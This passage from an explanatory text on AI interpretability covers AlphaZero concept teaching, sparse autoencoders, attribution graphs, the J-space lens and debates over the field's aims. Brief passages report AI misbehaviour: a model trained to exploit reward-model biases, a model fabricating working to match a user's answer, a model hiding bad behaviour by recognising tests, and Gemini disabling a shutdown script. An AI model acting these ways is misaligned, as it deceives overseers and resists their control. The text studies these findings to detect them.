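at every step. Here *z*⁺ is the network's activations for a position in the chosen line, *z*⁻ is its activations at the same step of a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Suppose there were only three activations, with values (3, 1, 2) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 4) in the rejected one. The list (1, 0, 0) gives 3 for the chosen line and 1 for the rejected line, so it passes. The list (0, 0, 1) gives 2 and 4, so it fails. In practice, the two scores must also differ by some minimum amount, since a list of zeros would otherwise pass. Each additional step or rejected line adds a condition, which leaves fewer candidates. From these, the method picks the list whose entries have the smallest total size, which favours concepts that involve few activations. The team reversed the inequality for plans that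 work by preventing something, and left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally.

The researchers looked for new concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these seemed most likely to reveal them. The stronger version was only 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 61 per cent against the weaker. They chose which layers to study by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. Using 17,184 positions, they found that the activations in layer 19 varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The team treats this number as a proxy for the number of concepts, but it is a crude one, because an unusual position can add a direction even if there is no idea behind it.

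The team tested whether another network could learn each candidate concept, and removed the 97.6 per cent that failed. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the positions exemplifying the concept. The team trained it to copy the finished version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the cases the team reports, the student trained on the concept's examples learned the concept much faster. After 50 passes through them, it was as good at the concept as self-play would have made it after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps. Students trained on a concept also improved more on random positions than those trained on random positions, so the examples apparently improved their general chess as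 well.

The second filter tested for novelty. The team tried to reconstruct each concept's direction as a mixture of the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then as a mixture of those in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than two in every hundred candidates survived both filters. The test compares concepts with the games people have played, not with everything people know, and a grandmaster may understand an idea well but seldom get the chance to use it.

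The team turned a surviving concept into puzzles by looking for other positions where, at every step, AlphaZero's chosen line contained at least as much of the concept as a rejected line. In one, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack an exposed king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and starts to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to improve its position, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

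### The grandmasters' test

Schut's team recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, a different set for each player. The players first tried to solve four puzzles per concept and wrote down their reasoning. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The team assigned puzzles to the first or last stage at random and gave the players no labels for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

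| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25 per cent) | 24 of 51 (47 per cent) |

All four players improved, though one accounts for nearly half of the gain. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which measures how far chance could have moved the average. That seems too small, because if we treat each concept as one observation, those counts and that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. If we instead ignore the ties and suppose the other ten scores were equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would rise about once in 18 tries. The scores therefore suggest that the players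 learned something, but they are far from conclusive, and the team calls the study a proof of concept.

Seeing a dozen or more of AlphaZero's surprising moves may also have taught the players simply to look for surprising moves, rather than to understand the concepts. Schut's team acknowledges this possibility but thinks it matters less for world champions, who routinely search for non-obvious ideas. To test it, other grandmasters could study AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions and then attempt the same final puzzles. The team made that comparison with networks but not with people.

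It is clearer that the players could not state the concepts. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, so that Black will chase it away by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens the black king's cover. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. This sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but losing if it is not.

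The same player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before study and two of the four new ones afterwards. In another puzzle for the concept, the player explained very well why a quiet queen move was useful. The move stops a knight from advancing, protects a pawn and prepares a pawn advance that the player called "not natural". But the player's explanation covered only that position, not what it has in common with the bishop puzzle. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages, often by placing the pieces better. They admit that their description may not capture the concept fully and that the link between the puzzles is not obvious. Much ordinary strong chess also fits this description, so a reader could hardly use it to pick out the right positions.

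The team also measured how the concept's direction relates to the directions for known concepts, and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. A player can use these links to see which familiar ideas are related to the concept, but the concept still lacks a definition.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go professionals have been learning from superhuman programs for years without researchers choosing what to teach them. The best-known example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised the experts watching. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) wrote that people still did not understand the general concept behind the move.

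*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. The study covers more than 5.8 million moves played from 1950 to 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare each move with the program's own choices, which required generating 58 billion hypothetical patterns of play, or about 10,000 per move. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

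This evidence covers far more play than the chess study, and it comes from real games. But nobody controlled what the players studied, and the researchers claim only that the programs may have prompted players to explore and so to improve. Because a program judged the moves, a player who memorised a program's openings would seem to decide better without having learned any concept. The new moves may have been memorised too, since a move counts as new the first time someone plays it in a professional game, even if the player got it from a program. The program's judgments can also be wrong, as KataGo's were about rings of stones. The Go record therefore shows that human play can improve alongside contact with stronger systems, but not whether the players learned concepts or copied moves.

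### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues think part of the problem is vocabulary. Chess players have words such as "fork" and "pin" for patterns that would otherwise take longer to describe. People have no such words for concepts that only machines have, so Hewitt's team proposes to coin them. They also think familiar words mislead. For example, researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a unit in a language network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new word would have reminded people that the network's concept probably differs from the human one.

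Hewitt's team accepts that it may always be possible to describe a concept at greater length in existing words, but points out that such a description would be clumsy and would not combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new word is therefore useful once people know what it means, but it doesn't help them learn the meaning, and the team distinguishes being able to refer to a concept from understanding it. Hewitt's team thinks people can learn only concepts just beyond what they already know, which is why Schut's team went to world champions.

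A language model converts each word it reads into a list of numbers called an embedding. To add a new word, researchers create an embedding for it, write prompts that contain the word, and pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training adjusts only the new embedding until the model favours the preferred answers. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before on prompts without the word.

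Hewitt's team first used this to give human concepts to Gemma, a Google language model. When they asked it to ensure that an answer had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, it never complied on their test questions. It complied much more often when they replaced "ensure" with a trained word. They trained another word to make the model's answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma strongly favours 5 and 7, so it had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding a randomly chosen number in 100 guesses. Someone guessing at random would have a 69 per cent chance after ten. The new word greatly improved Gemma's chances.

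They then tried the other direction. Gemma wrote several answers to each instruction and rated them, and the team trained a word on the contrast between its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. Gemma gave its answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 when the request put "extremely" before the word, and 3.2 when it put "extremely not" before it. When a request for a tiramisu recipe used "extremely not", Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. A person could learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low marks, but the ratings used to train the word already showed this preference.

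In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers asked models to explain the new words. They had trained one word to make the model give incorrect answers, and the model correctly described this behaviour when answering a questionnaire. They also combined words for short answers, numerical answers and a third property they call "likely". The new words worked better than putting examples in the prompt, especially when the combination included "likely".

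*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) recounts another, odder result from the follow-up, in which a model offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. The synonym makes no sense to an English speaker, but asking the model for "a lack answer" did make its responses substantially shorter. A person could learn to use "lack" this way and rely on it every day without knowing why it works.

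### Skill and theory

The grandmasters may have gained something similar but richer in chess. A player who can find AlphaZero's move in a new position has a skill. With a theory, she could also write down when the plan works and why, and a student could use her account to find cases she had never seen. So far the grandmasters are closer to the young hawks that learned to perch, because they improved through examples and practice. To pass on what they learned, they would probably have to give students the same puzzles.

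These results do best on the prediction test, since the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero's moves more often after study. But the players relied on their own judgement, and nobody else can examine the explanation behind their predictions. The two short explanations of a concept are both unsatisfactory. The list of numbers that defines it is far shorter than the network but can't be interpreted without it. The team's description in words is readable but too vague to recover the concept. Neither explanation covers what AlphaZero cannot do, or the positions in which the concept would make it play badly.

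It is also unclear whether the concepts carry over to other networks. An earlier version of AlphaZero learned them only when the researchers taught it, and that version came from the same training run. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared how the networks would answer the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening. Two networks gave one of Black's two main replies a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two strongly favoured the other reply. Experts consider the replies about equally good, so this may be only a difference in preference. To find out whether the concepts differ too, researchers would have to extract them from separately trained networks and compare them.

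Schut's team suggests that its method could work for other systems, but chess made every step easier. AlphaZero's search supplies pairs of better and worse plans, and its evaluations of them are reliable enough to treat as correct answers. A biologist who learned to anticipate a model's predictions about proteins would need laboratory results to know whether she had learned a new concept or one of the model's mistakes.

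## How much of a large language model has been explained

Schut's team studied a network that handled one subject, and a reliable evaluation could show which of its moves were right. A large language model uses the same weights to write recipes, correct code and translate letters, and most of that work can't be checked so reliably. Researchers who want to explain the model must first find out what its activations represent. Amodei recalls in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic's researchers found some neurons in language models that clearly stood for single words or ideas, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of them.

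### Three features in two neurons

Researchers put much of the mixing down to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A layer with two neurons is enough to show how this works. Its activations are a point on a flat sheet. Suppose the layer has to keep track of whether a text is in French, whether it is a recipe and whether it concerns law. Three directions on a flat sheet can't all be at right angles, but the network can space them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

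French = (1, 0)

recipe = (−0.5, 0.87)

law = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can read a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching entry in the feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero. A French text with neither of the other features puts the activations at (1, 0), which gives totals of 1 for French and −0.5 for the other two. The negative totals become zero, so all three readings are correct. A French recipe puts the activations at the sum of its two features' directions, (0.5, 0.87), which gives totals of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The −1 becomes zero, so the right features appear, but at half strength. If a text has all three features, their directions cancel out and all three readings are zero.

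The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together. If each is present in 5 per cent of texts, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 0.7 per cent. But neither neuron represents a single feature. The first is high for French and low for recipes and law, and the second distinguishes recipes from law but does not respond to French. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles.

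### What a sparse autoencoder recovers

To separate the mixed features again, researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that they train on the model's activations. Its input is the list of activations *x* at one place in the model for one token. From this it computes a much longer list of strengths *f*, one for each unit, with negative values set to zero. Each unit also has a direction *d*, and the autoencoder reconstructs the input by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

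*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Training adjusts the strengths and directions to minimise

*Loss* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and the reconstruction. The second penalizes every unit in use, with a weight *λ* that the researchers choose, so most strengths stay at zero. The directions must have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions huge.

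In this method, a feature is one of these units, with its direction and its rule for switching on. People name it after reading the passages that activate it most. Some names are quite subtle, such as "genres of music that express discontent", a feature Amodei mentions.

The units depend on the researchers' choices as well as on the model. In the two-neuron example, describing a French recipe takes two units at full strength, for a penalty of 2*λ*. A single unit for French recipes, pointing towards (0.5, 0.87), would describe the same activations for a penalty of *λ*. If French recipes are common and a unit is available, training will favour the combined unit. Researchers therefore can't find out how many concepts a model has by counting the units.

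The reconstruction also leaves things out. When a single feature has strength *s*, the loss is lowest if the autoencoder outputs *s* − *λ*/2. With a penalty *λ* of 0.2, it outputs 0.9 for a strength of 1 and drops anything below 0.1. Features too rare to get their own unit are also lost. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the reconstruction error is significant and shows no sign of disappearing. The team also found improvements hard to interpret because nobody knew how small the error had to be for any given purpose.

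Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3 per cent of the model's concepts, though the billion is an estimate. They also showed that features can affect behaviour. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

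### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features doesn't explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. Using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they built a "replacement model", in which a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, replaces the model's ordinary neurons. It is trained to predict the neurons' output, whereas an autoencoder is trained to reproduce its own input. For a given prompt, they then drew an *attribution graph* of the active features, with links showing how much each feature raises or lowers the others. They discarded weak links and grouped similar features by hand.

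One prompt required the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have reached its answer, "Austin", by repeating a memorised association or by first working out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming group then both made "Austin" a more likely answer. The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently used both the two steps and the shortcut.

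The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group of features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When the team suppressed that group instead, the model produced words that were not capitals. The team also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and substituted the California features from that run for the Texas features in the Dallas run, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". The team had fixed its labels and groups before measuring these effects, so it could not adjust them to fit the results.

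The method also found evidence that the model plans rhymes in advance, though the team had expected it to improvise each line and find a rhyme at the end. When the model was asked for a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". A general language model was considering candidates for a future word and working towards one of them, a small instance of the search that Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about. The team found such features in only about half the poems it examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked features for the planned words.

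Another case bears on whether a system pursues a score or has only acquired many habits. Other researchers had trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. Lindsey's team found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 dialogues they tried, but in only one of the same 100 requests without the dialogue format. The model tended to follow a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself, though nobody had trained it to. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of starting such a verse from about 48 per cent to 12.

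The model also recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, another way to score well with the reward models and one it had been trained on. Most of the influence on this answer came from ordinary cooking features that had become directly linked to chocolate. The bias features contributed only a little, but suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". A general goal and a specific habit can thus both contribute to the same answer.

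### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey's team says its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. This figure is rough and covers only prompts the researchers chose, so it doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of what the model does. Even in the successful cases, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the simplified diagrams they published leave out more.

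On each prompt, the replacement's activations don't quite match the original's, so the team adds "error nodes" that make up the difference but that nobody can interpret. The replacement also copies the original's attention patterns, so the graph can show what the model did with a piece of information but not why it attended to it.

In one prompt, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated it. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written working changed to fit. They showed that the working did not describe how the model reached its answer, but their method could not explain why the model relied on the user's claim.

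The replacement might also reach the right output by a route that the original doesn't use. Experiments on the original only partly guard against this, because the researchers hold some earlier activations fixed when they intervene, which makes some of the agreement with the graph automatic. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output. They also warn that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only very modest evidence that it was safe, because they could easily have missed the relevant computation.

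### A curve for counting

Some structure is awkward to describe as a list of features. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text with lines of a fixed width, where it has to judge whether the next word will fit. The model receives tokens of varying length and no count of characters, so it has to count them itself. They found that the counts lie along a curve in the activations. Each feature responds to a stretch of the curve, but the curve gives a shorter description than a list of the features. Attention then twists the curve so that the model can compare the current count with the line width.

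This curve resembles the circular arrangement in modular addition, and the explanation has some of the same strengths. The researchers confirmed it by intervening on the activations, and they found strings of characters that disrupt the count. But the explanation covers one narrow skill, and the researchers had to recognise the curve themselves because the feature-finding method had broken it into pieces. A model may contain many other simple shapes that nobody has yet recognised in its lists of features.

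### Networks trained to be easier to read

Another approach is to train a new network with a simpler structure. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, trained language models in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron had few connections. They then removed as much of each model as they could while preserving its performance on a simple task. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about as well. Each circuit could perform its task on its own, and removing only that circuit from the full network severely damaged performance.

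*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, compares these circuits with a well-known one from 2022. The older circuit, for a simple behaviour in an ordinary model, involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 in total, and left out the neurons. The sparse models do roughly comparable tasks with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

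Later work tried to explain the sparse networks one weight at a time. The weights that are zero need no explanation, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. In a dense model, the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

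The OpenAI essay concedes that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits, and that the method itself can't scale to the largest models. DeepMind's team likewise sees no sign that networks built to be interpretable will become efficient enough to compete with the largest models.

An explanation of a sparse network applies to a dense one only if the two work alike. Gao and colleagues address this with "bridges", which convert activations between a sparse model and an existing dense one so that a mixture of their layers can still predict text. If researchers can use bridges to transfer an explanation to the dense model and confirm it by intervening there, they will have explained a network that people wanted. Otherwise they will understand only the network they built, as ARC's researchers did in their work on the second-largest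 number.

### Words a model is ready to produce

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that needs no sparse autoencoder. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its activations would alter the activations at the final layer, from which the model picks its words:

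*J* = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

The researchers averaged over many positions in 1,000 prompts so that *J* reflects a general tendency rather than one particular text. Multiplying a layer's activations by *J* and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. They call this method the Jacobian lens, because a table of derivatives like *J* is called a Jacobian. The *J-space* is their name for the activations that can be made by combining a few of the resulting word directions, typically no more than 25.

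Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruit. As the model wrote, "orange" headed the lens's list in several layers. When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, the list first showed "nine" and then "seven". The lens also gives another view of counting. When the model was told to count silently, the lens showed "forty" at the end of a 40-character line, along with close alternatives such as 39 and 41.

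The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in any layer's activations. To find out how much that part matters, the researchers recorded the activations for a concept and split them into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and a part outside it. They then asked the model to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they tried to replace its choice with another item.

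| What the researchers swapped | Share of trials in which the new item reached the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The pure word directions | 88 per cent |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59 per cent |
| The part of the concept outside it | 5 per cent |

The researchers had scaled all the changes to the same size. When they also prevented the outside part from affecting the J-space in later layers, the outside part's effect fell to zero. The small part therefore seems to control what the model can report, but not everything the model does. According to Anthropic's summary, a model without its J-space still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex reasoning. In one experiment, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense while "past" never appeared in the J-space. The word appeared there when the researchers asked the model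 when the events took place.

If a model reasons using representations of things it might go on to write, as the account claims, then teaching it what to write in one situation should change its reasoning in another. The team tested this by training a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same contexts without any interruption, even though the team had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new concepts from the J-space largely undid the improvement. This is a better test of the account than another successful reading of the activations would have been, because a general claim about the model led to a new training method that worked.

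The lens is biased towards human vocabulary. Its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. A concept that people have no word for, like AlphaZero's, would be invisible or would appear under the nearest familiar name. The lens's readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the model. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, commented on the work at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*. Anthropic kept revising its report, partly in response to their queries. There is still little independent evidence, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* offers a small reproduction on an open model.

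### How much understanding to aim for

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He was willing to bet strongly on something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive first. He cited an exercise in which one group deliberately introduced a fault into a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Those groups knew there was a fault to find, whereas a scan would also have to show when nothing is wrong. Weeks earlier, Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had written that the gaps in their understanding were unacceptably large if the aim was to guarantee that powerful systems are safe. The two positions are compatible, since Amodei was describing where the field was heading and Lindsey and colleagues were describing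 their present tools.

By late 2025, DeepMind's team had changed its goal. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, who runs the team and had led the study of modular addition, reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". The team's post lists superposition and the errors of sparse autoencoders among the obstacles. Another is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one, so the experiment understates what the disabled part was doing. Models also now act over many steps and use tools, which makes their behaviour far more complicated than completing a sentence. The team wants researchers to choose a practical problem, measure success on it and try simple methods first.

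*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for concrete goals over complete understanding. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction for this recognition in the model's activations. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

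In another case from the team's post, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once they clarified this in the prompt, the model always complied.

The OpenAI essay replies that a method which works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. It compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who works this way can hold false assumptions for a long time, and may notice several of them at once when she switches to a proper debugger. Understanding should also transfer better to future systems that differ from today's. The Sonnet case partly supports this argument. Subtracting a direction revealed behaviour that the tests had missed, but without knowing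 what else the direction represents, nobody can be sure that 8 per cent is the right figure or that the same method will work on the next model.

Some readers of DeepMind's post objected that important science rarely begins with a plan for its use. One asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would change before they had the theories. The team agreed that undirected research might well produce the biggest breakthroughs and said part of the field should pursue it, but thought researchers were already drawn to it more than its value warranted. Another reader answered that most progress comes from modest improvements. The two sides disagree mainly about how to divide effort, and both accept that current explanations are very incomplete.

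In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that the ambitious goal makes sense. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and people want an explanation short enough to hold in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, the model could presumably have been far smaller. An explanation that keeps only the main patterns will lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also think the field's record is poor. One team spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, and its explanation worked less well after a slight change in the format of the task.

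The argument from size is weaker than it looks, because a trained network can be much larger than the method it has learned, as modular addition showed. A theory also needn't list every fact a model has stored, just as thermodynamics doesn't list the positions of molecules. The argument from unusual cases is harder to answer. A neat account of how KataGo judges safety would have left out the exception for stones in a ring, and an explanation that can't rule out such exceptions doesn't establish what the system cannot do.

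Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should work from the top down, as meteorologists do. Researchers would study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to make models more honest or remove dangerous knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues agree that top-down methods are useful, but point out that researchers have to guess which concept to look for. Guessing will often be the hardest part, and it will get harder as models become more capable. In the rhyming experiment, Lindsey and colleagues guessed wrong and discovered their mistake from the graph.

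### Who understands an automated explanation

Examining 30 million features at a minute each would take one person about 250 years of full-time work. Anthropic therefore has an AI system read the passages that activate each feature and write its label. DeepMind's team reports that AI agents can now carry out some investigations from start to finish.

Researchers often score a label by having a second system predict, from the label alone, how strongly the feature responds to each word of a new passage. Suppose the label is "Texas cities" and the words are "flew from Dallas with cowboys". The predictions are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, and the true strengths are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4. The correlation is 0.875, a high score, even though the label doesn't account for the feature's response to "cowboys". The choice of passages matters too. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a neuron in BERT, an early language model,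 that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers looked at a different collection of text and found a different meaning.

The OpenAI essay proposes a stricter test. Researchers would replace the model's real activations with those predicted from the explanations and measure how much worse the model performs. If the explanations miss something the model needs, its performance should fall. The essay acknowledges that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures the field can devise, and that researchers use weaker ones so that they can see any progress. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined, and that a mechanistic explanation must be causal and open to refutation. These requirements concern the relation between an explanation and a network,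 so an explanation could meet them perfectly even if no person could follow it.

Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability "ultimately a human project", because their methods are useful only if people can understand and trust the results. One difficulty is that the labels for a model's features can be far too long to read. Thirty million labels of ten words each come to 300 million words, or about 3,000 long books, without describing how the features interact. This is still much shorter than the model. An AI system with access to all of it might answer questions about the model very well, but those answers would not give the people asking a theory of the model.

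A reader of the OpenAI essay asked what full understanding could mean. No person can keep all the detail of a large model in mind. A person might look up the parts relevant to one question, but to be certain of the answer, she would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides them. The reader had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but had become less optimistic because networks repair themselves and contain parts that work against one another.

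People can still check some explanations they couldn't have produced. If an AI system had proposed the Texas step, a researcher could have swapped in California and checked whether the model answered "Sacramento," without trusting the system. This kind of check works for a claim that a particular part of a model has a particular effect. It is much less useful for a claim that a model contains no hidden goal, because no single experiment covers the whole network, and the researcher would again depend on an AI system to choose where to look.

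## Whether a general theory of trained networks is possible

A general theory of trained networks would let researchers predict part of a network's structure from its training and data before examining it, and rule out other structures. Pieces of such a theory exist, though mostly for simple networks or artificial data.

### Predicting what training will do

Take a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂. The right answer is always *s* times the input. If the loss is half the squared error on an input of 1, gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at these rates:

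d*w*₁/d*t* = *w*₂(*s* − *w*₁*w*₂)

d*w*₂/d*t* = *w*₁(*s* − *w*₁*w*₂)

If the two weights start out equal, their product *a* grows at the rate 2*a*(*s* − *a*), where *s* is its target value. The product therefore hardly moves at first, then rises quickly and levels off. Starting from 0.001, it gets halfway to a target of 4 after 1.04 units of time and halfway to a target of 1 after 3.45. When the product with a target of 4 is halfway there, the one with a target of 1 has reached less than 1 per cent of its target.

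A deep linear network is a stack of layers without the step that turns negative numbers into zero. With suitable data and starting weights, it behaves like a collection of these pairs. The data contain separate patterns that link inputs to outputs, and the network learns the strongest first. We can calculate the strength of each pattern before training. In a dataset describing living things, for example, the difference between animals and plants would probably be a stronger pattern than the difference between roses and daisies, so the network would learn it earlier. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to 2014 work by Andrew Saxe and others.

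The same equations also show that *w*₁² − *w*₂² keeps its starting value throughout training, because the terms in its rate of change cancel. This limits which solutions training can reach. Suppose the weights start at 0.5 and 0.3 and the target is 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights multiply to 1, but training can reach only one of them, about 1.04 and 0.96. The quantity is conserved because of a symmetry, since doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. This is an instance of Noether's principle connecting conservation laws with symmetries. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks have similar conserved quantities, though ordinary training on random batches of data changes them slightly and in predictable ways.

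A deep linear network can represent only straight-line relations, which limits how much we can learn from it about real systems. Nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, but the nonlinear cases that theorists have solved each cover a small part of the subject, and nobody has a framework that unites them.

### A fractal predicted from the data

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted part of a transformer's internal structure from its training data. They generated the data with *hidden Markov models*, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

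One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts reading in the middle should give each of the three steps a one-third chance of coming next. Suppose the first digit is a 1. It was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the first is twice as likely. The observer should now believe that the random digit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. In general, after seeing a symbol *x*, the observer should update as follows:

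new belief = (old belief × *T*ˣ) / (sum of the entries in old belief × *T*ˣ)

The table *T*ˣ gives, for each pair of states, the chance of moving from the first to the second while emitting *x*. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

An observer who has seen "01" and one who has seen "10" should both give the next digit an even chance of being 0 or 1. But the first can be certain that the digit after that will be 0, while the second should give it a 75 per cent chance of being 1. To predict as well as possible, an observer has to distinguish these two histories even though they give the same odds for the next digit. Shai's team therefore expected a transformer to distinguish such histories too, although its training rewards only predicting the next symbol.

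A belief about three states is three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each new symbol the observer sees moves the point. For the source in the team's main experiment, which has three hidden states and three symbols, the points an observer's beliefs can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The team could calculate this fractal from the source alone.

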